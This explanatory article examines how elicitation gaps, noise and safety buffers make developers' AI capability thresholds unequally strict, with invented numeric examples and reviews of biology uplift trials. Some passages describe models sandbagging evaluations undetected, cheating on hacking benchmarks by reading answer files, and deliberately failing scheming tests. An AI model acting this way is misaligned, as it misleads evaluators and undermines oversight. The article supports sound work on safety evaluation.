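# How test sensitivity and safety buffers make AI capability thresholds unequally strict

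## What are capability thresholds, and how are they tested?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which an AI developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. These can include filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy with several thresholds. Most concern help with biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI systems that do AI research or act on their own.

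Two thresholds in the same policy can read as equally strict and still take effect at different levels of true capability. The *nominal threshold* is the threshold as worded in the policy. The *effective trigger level* is a model's true capability when the safeguards take effect, and the lower it is relative to the nominal threshold, the stricter the threshold is. The two differ because developers cannot observe true capability. Staff run tests, interpret the scores and make a decision, and each step can shift when the safeguards take effect. If they take effect on time in biology but late in cyber, the policy is stricter about biology, even though its text does not show this.

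### From threat scenario to safeguard

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), setting a threshold starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could cause severe harm with an AI model's help, or how the model could cause it alone. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff then work out what the model would have to be capable of for that scenario to happen. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly defines its "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimal capabilities a model must have to bring the harm about. The description of these capabilities becomes the nominal threshold.

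OpenAI runs a suite of automated evaluations on every model the framework covers, and sets an "indicative" score in advance at which the model may have reached a threshold. Slower studies can follow, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model or experiments in a real laboratory. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then concludes that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper study. Scores alone don't determine its conclusion, because it also considers how sound the methods were. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

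OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

OpenAI went through this whole process more or less publicly in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, but kept testing the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. This is an example of *saturation*, where models score so high that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the test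 material in training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the first Critical model, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

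### What a test can miss

In an invented example, a developer decides that a model gives a novice dangerous help if it can solve 70 of 100 laboratory problems. A determined user with good tools and many attempts could get one model to solve 75. The developer's testers allow it one attempt per problem, and it solves 62.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance in a test, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for the task), repeated attempts and more computing power. The 13 points between 62 and 75 are the *elicitation gap*. If the developer treats 62 as the model's best score, it will announce a *rule-out*, a finding that the model is below the threshold. This result is a *false negative*, because the model is above the threshold. A test's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a model that has the capability. If ten models truly reached 70 and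 the test flagged eight of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%.

The usual remedy is a *safety buffer*, the distance between the nominal threshold and the lower score at which a developer sets its alarm, called the *alert threshold*. If the alert threshold is 60, the buffer is 10 points, and the model that scored 62 now sets off the alarm. Suppose the same company also has a hacking threshold of 70 with an alarm at 60, but its hacking test draws out 25 points less than a determined attacker would. If both tests' gaps stay constant, a model sets off the biology alarm when its true capability is 73 but the hacking alarm only at 85, even though the two thresholds and buffers are the same.

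Developers try to keep the gap small. OpenAI tests with a model's most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do, because elicitation techniques keep improving after the test. OpenAI also aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall" (recall is another name for sensitivity), but its framework's chapter on measurement sets no figure for recall.

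A model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this in evaluations without being detected. Testers had pushed it to do so, so the result is not evidence that it underperforms unprompted. But when a monitor flags nothing, that is only weak evidence that a low score reflects the model's real ability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that covers legal requirements, notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. Similarly, someone who fails a driving theory exam is not ready to drive, but someone who passes may not be ready either. The inference from failure holds only if the candidate made a real attempt. Using a low score to rule out a threshold is therefore in some tension with the view that every score is a lower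 bound. The two are compatible only if the score is so far below the threshold that better elicitation could not plausibly close the gap, which requires a buffer.

### The thresholds now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Google published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company would develop the framework further, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for OpenAI's November models, still has High and Critical evaluations. The table paraphrases the frameworks' wording.

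| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | Known weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: a substitute for scarce experts | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |
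| **Cyber** | No separate row | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| **AI research and autonomy** | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly through automation. Separate row: systems in a position to commit sabotage with catastrophic effects | High: like a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | Acceleration: AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: does the work of any team of Google's AI capability researchers |

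Anthropic's table has no separate row for cyber, so hacking skill alone does not cross a threshold there. OpenAI has thresholds for AI research but not for autonomy itself, which it lists as a subject for further study. Google's biology level also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google also has lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe.

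The thresholds in this table measure different things. The lower biological thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI concern help to a novice, while Anthropic's upper one concerns replacing a specialist of a kind that may number a few hundred worldwide. The AI research thresholds are set in terms of a whole research staff or the speed of the entire field. Google defines its biology and cyber levels by expected harm, which depends on the number of attackers and the quality of defences as well as on the model. These quantities cannot be converted into one another, even when they share a label. OpenAI uses "High" both for help to a would-be poisoner and for the value of a mid-career engineer.

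The baselines vary as well. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with that of the tools available in 2021, and research productivity with that of its own staff in 2024. Anthropic asks which specialists a team would need if only the AI models of 2023 existed. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. All else equal, an older baseline makes a threshold easier to reach, because more of the model's help counts as new.

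Thresholds with similar wording can differ in strictness. Google's automation level concerns the work of "any team" of its researchers on AI capabilities. If that means every team, the level resembles Anthropic's, but if one team is enough, a much weaker model would cross it. Google also requires roughly comparable costs, while Anthropic accepts costs within a factor of five.

### Why every score is a proxy

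To measure directly how much a model helps novices, a developer would have to give it to some, withhold it from others, and see who could build a weapon. Nobody will run that experiment, so OpenAI instead tests whether a model can supply sensitive information across five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. These tests can overstate the help a novice would get, because someone with correct answers may still fail in the laboratory. They can also understate it, because a user who asks follow-up questions for months may get more from a model than the tests measure.

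Testing whether a model can replace a scarce specialist is harder still, because the specialist's value lies in work that nobody has done yet. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of some exploratory attempts. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it invents methods for computational biology, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for scientific creativity that could open dangerous lines of research. In a third, it modifies the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms in simulation. This last score is relevant to real weapons only if the results carry over from simulation to the laboratory and from harmless organisms to dangerous ones.

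Cyber tests measure the capability of concern more directly, since a working attack on a real browser is part of what the Critical threshold describes. But the threshold requires success against *many* hardened systems. The expert assessments that OpenAI described for Astra involved a browser and an operating system, so the company had to generalise from a small sample.

Developers can assess AI research capabilities partly by observing how much their models speed up work inside the company. Google does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge its models partly by their effect on its own work. Progress also comes from more staff and more computing power, which makes it hard to tell how much is due to the models. Anthropic requires that a doubling in the pace of progress be plausibly due in substantial part to automation. Doubling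 is a demanding standard because, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in computing power and methods combined, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain. Google's acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to speed up AI development, by which time the capability has already been in use for a while. Anthropic's wording also covers a speed-up that the company expects, which allows an earlier warning.

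### Where unequal strictness hides

Even if a policy's wording stays the same, its effective trigger level can change depending on how much capability the tests miss, how large the safety buffer is, or which rule applies when the results are in doubt.

Tests are likely to miss more capability in some domains than in others, for reasons Google gives in its policy. In biology and cyber, other actors may put far more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than Google puts into risk assessment, so Google concludes that its evaluations must be conservative. It expects no such imbalance in AI research.

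Buffers that start out equal can become unequal. Google intends its alert thresholds to trigger early enough to cover the time until the next full assessment. When a model reaches one but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold. If they did this a few times in one domain and never in another, the two domains would have different buffers under the same policy.

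Some test results don't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed one because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Google includes this rule in its definition of one level, for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Google's definitions of its biology and cyber levels have no such clause. Given the same ambiguous evidence, a developer that acts on doubt brings in safeguards at a lower true capability than one that waits for a positive finding. OpenAI's November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, carry a Critical rating in cyber and a High rating in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), an outside reader, doubted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that they deserve Critical in biology as well, but was not confident that they don't. OpenAI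 acted on its own doubt about cyber in August, when it tightened the controls on Astra more than three weeks before reaching a verdict.

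## How do missed capabilities and safety buffers change a threshold's strictness?

An elicitation gap makes a threshold laxer and a safety buffer makes it stricter. In the simplest case, the net effect is the difference between the two. Let c be a model's true capability, meaning what a determined user could get out of it, and let T be the nominal threshold. A test underestimates c by the elicitation gap, g. The test is also noisy, since the same model would score slightly differently on a different set of questions. Suppose this error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. The measured score is then c − g plus the error.

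The developer sets its alarm at T − b, where b is the buffer. Without any error, the alarm would sound once c − g reached T − b. Rearranging gives the effective trigger level:

c = T + g − b

When measurements have error, the alarm sometimes sounds earlier and sometimes later, at a mean level of T + g − b. This mean rises by one for each unit of gap and falls by one for each unit of buffer. The same rule gives the alarms at 73 and 85 in the previous section's invented tests. The formula assumes that safeguards take effect as soon as the alarm sounds. Any delay also adds to the trigger level.

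A model exactly at the threshold scores T − g on average, where g is the gap. With a buffer of b, the test misses the model whenever the error is smaller than g − b. The probability of a miss is Φ((g − b)/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its mean. The test's sensitivity at the threshold is one minus this probability. If the gap and the buffer are equal, the test misses half of all models at the threshold.

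Engineers who look for cracks in aircraft use the same formula. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor whose signal grows with the length of a crack, with normally distributed error, and an inspector who reports a crack when the signal passes a set level. Engineers often judge an inspection method by the crack length it catches nine times out of ten. This is more demanding than using the mean, the length it catches half the time, because missing half of such cracks could endanger passengers. The equivalent for an AI test is T + g − b + 1.28s. Engineers can fit their curve to cracks of known length, but AI developers have to estimate the gap in other ways.

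### An invented example in months

Comparing these quantities across domains requires a common unit. One candidate is a month of frontier progress, which is how much the best available models improve in a month. On this scale, if T is the threshold, a model at T + 3 is as capable as the best models will be three months after they reach it, if progress continues at the same pace.

Researchers and developers already use units like this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers set buffers either in months or in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also used months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which put openly available models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

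Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how to convert a difference in capability into months of progress. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.14 units above its predecessor o3, which is about three months of progress at that rate. The confidence interval for the rate is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, so the difference could be anywhere from two and a half to nearly four months.

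The numbers in the following table are illustrative and are not estimates for any developer's tests. All are in months, and the error s is 3 in each domain.

| | Gap g | Buffer b | Mean trigger level | Chance of missing a model at T | Level caught 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | 3 | 6 | T − 3 | 16% | T + 0.8 |
| **Cyber** | 9 | 6 | T + 3 | 84% | T + 6.8 |
| **Autonomy** | 2 | 0 | T + 2 | 75% | T + 5.8 |

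Biology and cyber have the same buffer, but their alarms sound six months apart on average. In biology the buffer is twice the gap, though the test still misses about one model in six at the threshold. In cyber the buffer covers only two thirds of the gap, so the alarm usually comes late. Autonomy has the best test of the three, with a gap of only two months, but it has no buffer, so its threshold is almost as lax as the one for cyber. Neither the buffer nor the test alone is therefore enough to judge how strict a threshold is.

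The miss rates also depend on the noise. If s doubles to 6, the chance of a miss rises from 16% to 31% in biology but falls from 84% to 69% in cyber. The cyber rate falls only because the scores are more erratic, so a model at the threshold sets off the alarm by luck more often. A developer that reported only the miss rate at the threshold could present this as an improvement in the test.

A larger buffer also causes more false alarms. In the example, a model three months short of the threshold sets off the biology alarm half the time and the cyber alarm about 2% of the time. When the biology alarm goes off, the safeguards restrict a model that, by the policy's own definition, doesn't need them yet. Xia and colleagues point out that lowering an alarm level always catches more cracks and causes more false alarms, so they hold that engineers can compare two inspection methods only at the same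 rate of false alarms. Likewise, sensitivities of 84% in biology and 16% in cyber don't by themselves show that the biology test is better, because a different alarm level could produce either figure.

### A published model of detection over time

The formula describes a single test of a single AI system. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models repeated testing of AI systems as they grow more dangerous.

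Bova and colleagues place danger on one scale, from zero to a maximum. Tests cover this scale, each aimed at a particular level. If a system's true danger is y, tests aimed above y don't detect any danger. Tests aimed below y detect danger at a rate r, called the test sensitivity function, which can vary from level to level. The rate is higher at levels where evaluators have more good tests. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger, so it is a lower bound on how dangerous the system is.

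For the estimate to be no higher than some level x, every test between x and y must have failed to detect anything. The probability of this is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

with the integral running from x to y. It comes from a simple observation: the chance that the highest detection falls in a thin slice of the scale is the detection rate in that slice, times the slice's width, times the chance that no test above it detects anything. If r is constant, the tests detect nothing over a stretch of length L with probability exp(−rL). The same law gives the chance that a radioactive atom survives for a given time.

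Bova and colleagues derive several measures of how well the tests work from this distribution. The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. They call it positive, but by their formula it is negative, because the tests never overestimate the level. With a constant rate, the average estimate settles at 1/r below the true level. The chance of having detected a crossing is one minus exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral now running from the threshold to the system's true level. They average the lag, the time between a crossing and its detection, only over crossings that the tests eventually detect.

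In their worked cases the threshold is at level 5, the maximum is 10, and danger rises by one level per time step. They chose the numbers for illustration:

| Detection rate | Average lag | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | about 0.5 | close to zero |
| 0.5 throughout | about 1.5 | just under 0.1 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | just under 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.27 | about 0.4 |

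The last two rows describe evaluators who lacked the resources to build tests for the most dangerous systems. The chance of a miss is exp(−x), where x is the sum of the rates at the levels the system passes through. With the higher rate, the system passes through one level at a rate of 2 and four levels at 0.1, so the sum is 2.4 and the chance of a miss is exp(−2.4), or about 0.09. With the lower rate, the sum is 0.9 and the chance is exp(−0.9), or about 0.41.

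The average lag falls from 1.5 in the second row to 1.27 in the fourth, even though the tests are worse. This is because tests that hardly work above level 6 mostly catch crossings early or not at all, and the average excludes the crossings they miss. A short average lag is therefore reassuring only if we also know how many crossings were missed, which is harder to find out.

The results also depend on which capability levels are tested well. When Bova and colleagues swapped the rates, so that strong testing began only above level 6, the average lag rose by about one time step. When they instead raised the threshold to a level where testing was weak, the chance of missing the crossing exceeded 80% in both scenarios. A developer with excellent tests for moderate danger can therefore have a very lax threshold for extreme danger.

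The formula T + g − b gives similar answers. With a constant rate r, the gap g is the tests' average shortfall, 1/r, which is half a level at a rate of 2 and two levels at a rate of 0.5. Without a buffer, the mean trigger levels are therefore 5.5 and 7. The average lag at the lower rate is 1.5 levels rather than 2 only because the scale ends at level 10, so the average excludes the longest delays.

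In this model, a system exactly at the threshold never sets off the alarm without a buffer, because no test can place it above its true level. Bova and colleagues note that a lower danger threshold gives evaluators more opportunities to detect a crossing. Placing the alarm below the threshold has the same effect. If the alarm sits one level below, tests with a rate of 2 miss 14% of systems at the threshold and tests with a rate of 0.5 miss 61%, so equal buffers still produce unequal strictness.

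Bova and colleagues did not put real values into their model. They considered published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, and concluded that the detection rate is hard to infer from such results. Their model is therefore most useful for comparing ways of testing, and the lags in the table are not forecasts.

### How the results change when the assumptions fail

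Both models put capability on a single scale, which is only roughly right. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 AI model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a set. One common factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. But three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number cannot fully capture capability. On their scale, several Anthropic models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

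Within a domain, uneven skills act like extra error. A test of general skill will rate a model too low if the model is stronger at the dangerous task than its general level suggests. Random unevenness would only increase s. But if one developer's models are consistently strong in code, a general test will understate their hacking ability every time, and that understatement belongs in g. More testing of the same kind would not reveal it.

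Delays in different domains can be compared in months, but three months' delay in cyber and two in autonomy may do very different amounts of harm. The invented example therefore shows which threshold takes effect later relative to its own wording, but not which delay is worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which tries to work out common thresholds for all companies, uses different measures for different domains. For cyber and biology, it starts from expected harm, which is the number of attacks times the chance of success times the damage per success. For AI research, it uses the speed of AI progress, because no single route to harm stands out.

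The assumption that tests never overstate danger is also doubtful. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 AI models a set of hacking tasks and checked how they had solved them. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), he reports that the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. In the other passes, they had found published solutions online or read the answer from the test's files. Outside hacking, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports signs of exposed answers and similar shortcuts in 67% of the runs it examined on one science benchmark.

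Cheating that adds h to a model's score lowers the mean trigger level to T + g − h − b. If cheating added four months in the cyber example, the alarm would sound at T − 1 instead of T + 3, and the chance of missing a model at the threshold would fall from 84% to 37%. The threshold would look reasonably strict because the cheating partly offset the capability the test missed. If the developer then closed the loopholes without increasing the buffer, the alarm would move back to T + 3, making the threshold four months laxer.

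A model that passes a cyber test by breaking into the test's files has shown some hacking skill, so the pass may not be a false positive. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) concedes that shortcuts in general can show some skill, but argues that they overstate the skill under test. It also describes errors that make scores too low. In many evaluations of AI agents, mistakes in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks, and if better software would prevent those mistakes, they are part of the elicitation gap. A score can therefore contain both kinds of error, and only reading the records of individual runs can separate them.

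Bova and colleagues list the risk that staff working to a deadline dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then look for evidence to justify doing so. A buffer so wide that it often causes false alarms could also increase this risk, which neither formula includes.

Independence between tests matters most when a developer runs several and treats an alarm from any one as sufficient. Suppose it runs three cyber tests, each with the gap, buffer and error in the example. If their errors are independent, the chance of missing a model at the threshold falls from 84% with one test to about 60% (0.84 cubed) with three. In biology, it falls from 16% to 0.4%. If the tests share all their errors, the second and third add nothing. Extra tests therefore reduce the chance of a miss by a larger proportion where the buffer already exceeds the gap, and they help only if they fail for different reasons.

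Different tests often fail for the same reason. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Several of the evaluations tested overlapping abilities, so the reviewers doubted that they were independent and concluded that together they were weaker evidence than their number suggested. The reviewers also objected that a model with some strategic awareness could deliberately do badly on the tests meant to detect that awareness. A model that did so consistently would defeat all the tests, however many there were.

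Repeating a test over time raises the same issue. If a developer tested steadily improving models every month, with an independent error each time, a lucky high score would often set off the alarm early. In the example, the first alarm would come on average about a month and a half before T + g − b. That benefit largely disappears if the developer reuses the same questions and software, because the error then carries over from month to month. Xia and colleagues report that the main source of variation in aircraft inspection is differences between cracks. Measuring the same crack again therefore adds less information than measuring a new one.

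The gap between measured and actual capability is unlikely to stay constant. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute gave models much more computing power per task than evaluators usually allow. Scores rose by between 0.3 percentage points on a software benchmark and about 12 on a broad exam of expert knowledge. On a set of hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the compute limit. Newer models generally gained more from large compute budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can miss more capability with each generation.

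A threshold therefore becomes laxer if the gap grows and the developer keeps the same buffer. Suppose a developer measured a gap of three months on last year's models and chose a buffer of six. Its threshold was then as strict as the biology threshold in the example. If the gap has since grown to nine months, the threshold is now only as strict as the cyber one. The alarm is delayed further if the gap keeps growing after a model reaches the threshold. Suppose the cyber gap is nine months at the threshold and grows by a quarter of a month for every further month of progress. The test then registers only three quarters of each month's improvement, so the alarm sounds four months late on average instead of three. If the gap grows by half a month per month, the alarm sounds six months late.

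The shape of the score scale can have a similar effect. Ho and colleagues model scores as an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. On that curve, rising from 85% to 95% takes about three times as much extra capability as rising from 50% to 60%. A ten-point buffer therefore covers a different number of months depending on where the developer sets the alarm.

The gap also depends on who the determined user is. Shah and colleagues say elicitation should aim to match what a motivated bad actor would do, but they don't say how much effort is enough. The same test can have a gap of three months against a lone amateur and nine months against a well-funded team. A developer that assumes the amateur in one domain and the team in another will choose different buffers, even if its tests are equally good.

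## How much do biological evaluations miss?

Biological evaluations can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. Refusals and tight time limits widen the elicitation gap, while a good exam score can overstate how much a model would help a beginner in the laboratory. The size of each error depends on the type of test.

### Written questions and design tasks

The most common biological tests are closed questions that a computer can mark. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, they made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some ask for general knowledge, and models may have seen the answers in training. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few trial participants found questions from two well-known sets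 posted online in full.

Troubleshooting questions are harder to look up. The best known come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems and gives credit only for selecting every correct statement from a list. Expert virologists averaged 22%. Claude Mythos 5.1, a model Anthropic offers only to vetted users, scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, so their average probably understates what a working virologist can do.

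Scores also depend on the testing software. When Anthropic updated its version of this test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these changes meaningful, but a safety buffer of three or four points on this test would be about the same size.

In design tasks, a model works as an agent and writes code over many steps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had agents program laboratory robots, design DNA fragments and try to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks, but agents did worse when a task required new reasoning instead of published methods. Anthropic sets a higher bar on a similar screening test. It becomes concerned only when a model meets five criteria for all ten viruses in the test, and Mythos 5.1 did so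 for one. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the automatic marking can reject valid designs and accept ones that would not work.

Refusals can lower scores in all of these tests. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their safeguards make them refuse, according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* by SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risk. Refusals seem to hinder people much less. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants who had models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. An evaluator who counts refusals as wrong answers can therefore miss a capability that a persistent user would reach. For the tests most prone to refusals, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, but even that version sometimes refused or underperformed.

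Evaluations also miss capability when they test a model without good tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an overview of the field, describes CRISPR-GPT, a language model with gene-editing software built around it. Junior researchers used it to plan and carry out successful experiments.

### Trials with people

A controlled trial measures help more directly by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 of them to have internet access alone. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

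The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instruction. Their five tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. All three were completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the internet group, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

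Some of the other results favoured the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with a model and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

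Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science and programming backgrounds, mostly did one task each, either with or without models.

Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. The exception to the overall gain was a long virology task, on which the unaided group scored 58% and the aided group 53%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, which left less for a model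 to add.

### Different definitions of uplift

Whether a trial finds "uplift", meaning added capability from a model, also depends on the definition. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, a team mostly from Amazon, proposed a common definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They ask developers to decide in advance who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are in scope and how much a model must improve people's plans.

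A trial of the framework on an unreleased model involved 527 non-experts, 139 of whom worked on biology. Of these, 45 wrote an attack plan with the internet alone and later revised it with the model, 45 had only the internet, and 49 had the model from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved the model. Uplift counted as material only if at least one measure improved by 10% of its scale, with statistical significance, in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four domains.

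Other criteria in the framework gave different results for the same biological plans. Experts judged that 19% of the plans contained expert-level instruction, above the framework's bar of 10%. For reliability, Gupta and colleagues based their bars on historical plots, setting them at a 26% chance of delivering the weapon and a 4% chance of mass casualties. For plans made with the model, technical experts estimated these chances at 7% and 2.6%, while experts on terrorism and security estimated them at 25% and 19.6%. The framework uses the lower estimate, so the plans fell below both bars. If it used the average, they would have exceeded the bar for mass casualties.

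The choice of participants also matters. The biology group excluded anyone with a completed degree in the life sciences, while Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A biology graduate therefore fits Anthropic's definition but could not have taken part in Amazon's study. Gupta and colleagues also compared the frameworks of six companies and agencies and found that only Amazon's explicitly requires that a model help people produce and deploy such weapons *reliably*. Their own framework finds uplift only if every criterion is met at once, and each added criterion makes that finding less likely. Two developers can therefore both report "no uplift" even if one used a much stricter standard than the other.

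### How large an uplift the trials could have missed

A trial's *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, much like the sensitivity of a test. For a one-sided comparison at the 5% level, a trial has 80% power if the true difference is about 2.49 standard errors (1.65 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power).

In the laboratory trial, the internet group completed the core tasks 6.6% of the time. If the true rate with a model were 20%, the standard error would be

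√(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.20 × 0.80/77) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.49 gives 13.4 points, which is the distance from 6.6% to 20%. The trial would thus have missed a tripling of the success rate about one time in five, and by the same calculation it would have missed a doubling about six times in ten. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected.

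The table applies similar calculations to the other results, using each study's own type of significance test.

| | Comparison | Result | Effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hong and colleagues, core tasks** | 77 with models, 76 without | 5.2% against 6.6% | 6.6% rising to about 20% |
| **Hong and colleagues, cell culture** | 77 with models, 76 without | 68.8% against 55.3% | 55% rising to about 74% |
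| **Zhang and colleagues, all task sets** | 57 people in two designs | Odds ratio 4.16 | Odds ratio of about 2 |
| **Gupta and colleagues, new biological plans** | 49 with the model, 90 without | No material uplift | About 0.7 standard deviations |

The figure for Zhang and colleagues comes from the width of their confidence interval, which implies a standard error of 0.245 on a logarithmic scale. The figure for Gupta and colleagues is based on the assumption that their correction for multiple comparisons covered about 30 measures. An effect of 0.7 standard deviations would put the average plan made with the model above about three quarters of those made without it. Suppose scores on an 11-point scale had a standard deviation of two points. The evaluation would then miss a true improvement of one point, the smallest that counts as material, more than six times in ten, even before applying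 the requirement that revised plans also improve.

Smaller trials can detect only very large effects. A 2025 laboratory pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, cited by Gupta and colleagues, had five people in each group. If nobody succeeded without AI, at least four of the five people with AI would have had to succeed for a one-sided exact test to reach significance. Anthropic's 2025 trials of how much AI helps people plan bioweapons had eight to ten people per condition. Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold uplift for Claude Sonnet 4, without a statistical test.

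Developers still draw conclusions from samples this small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Fewer of the plans made with Beam scored above zero. The report cautions that the sample was small and included an outlier, but it still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A sample too small to rank the models is also weak evidence for that conclusion.

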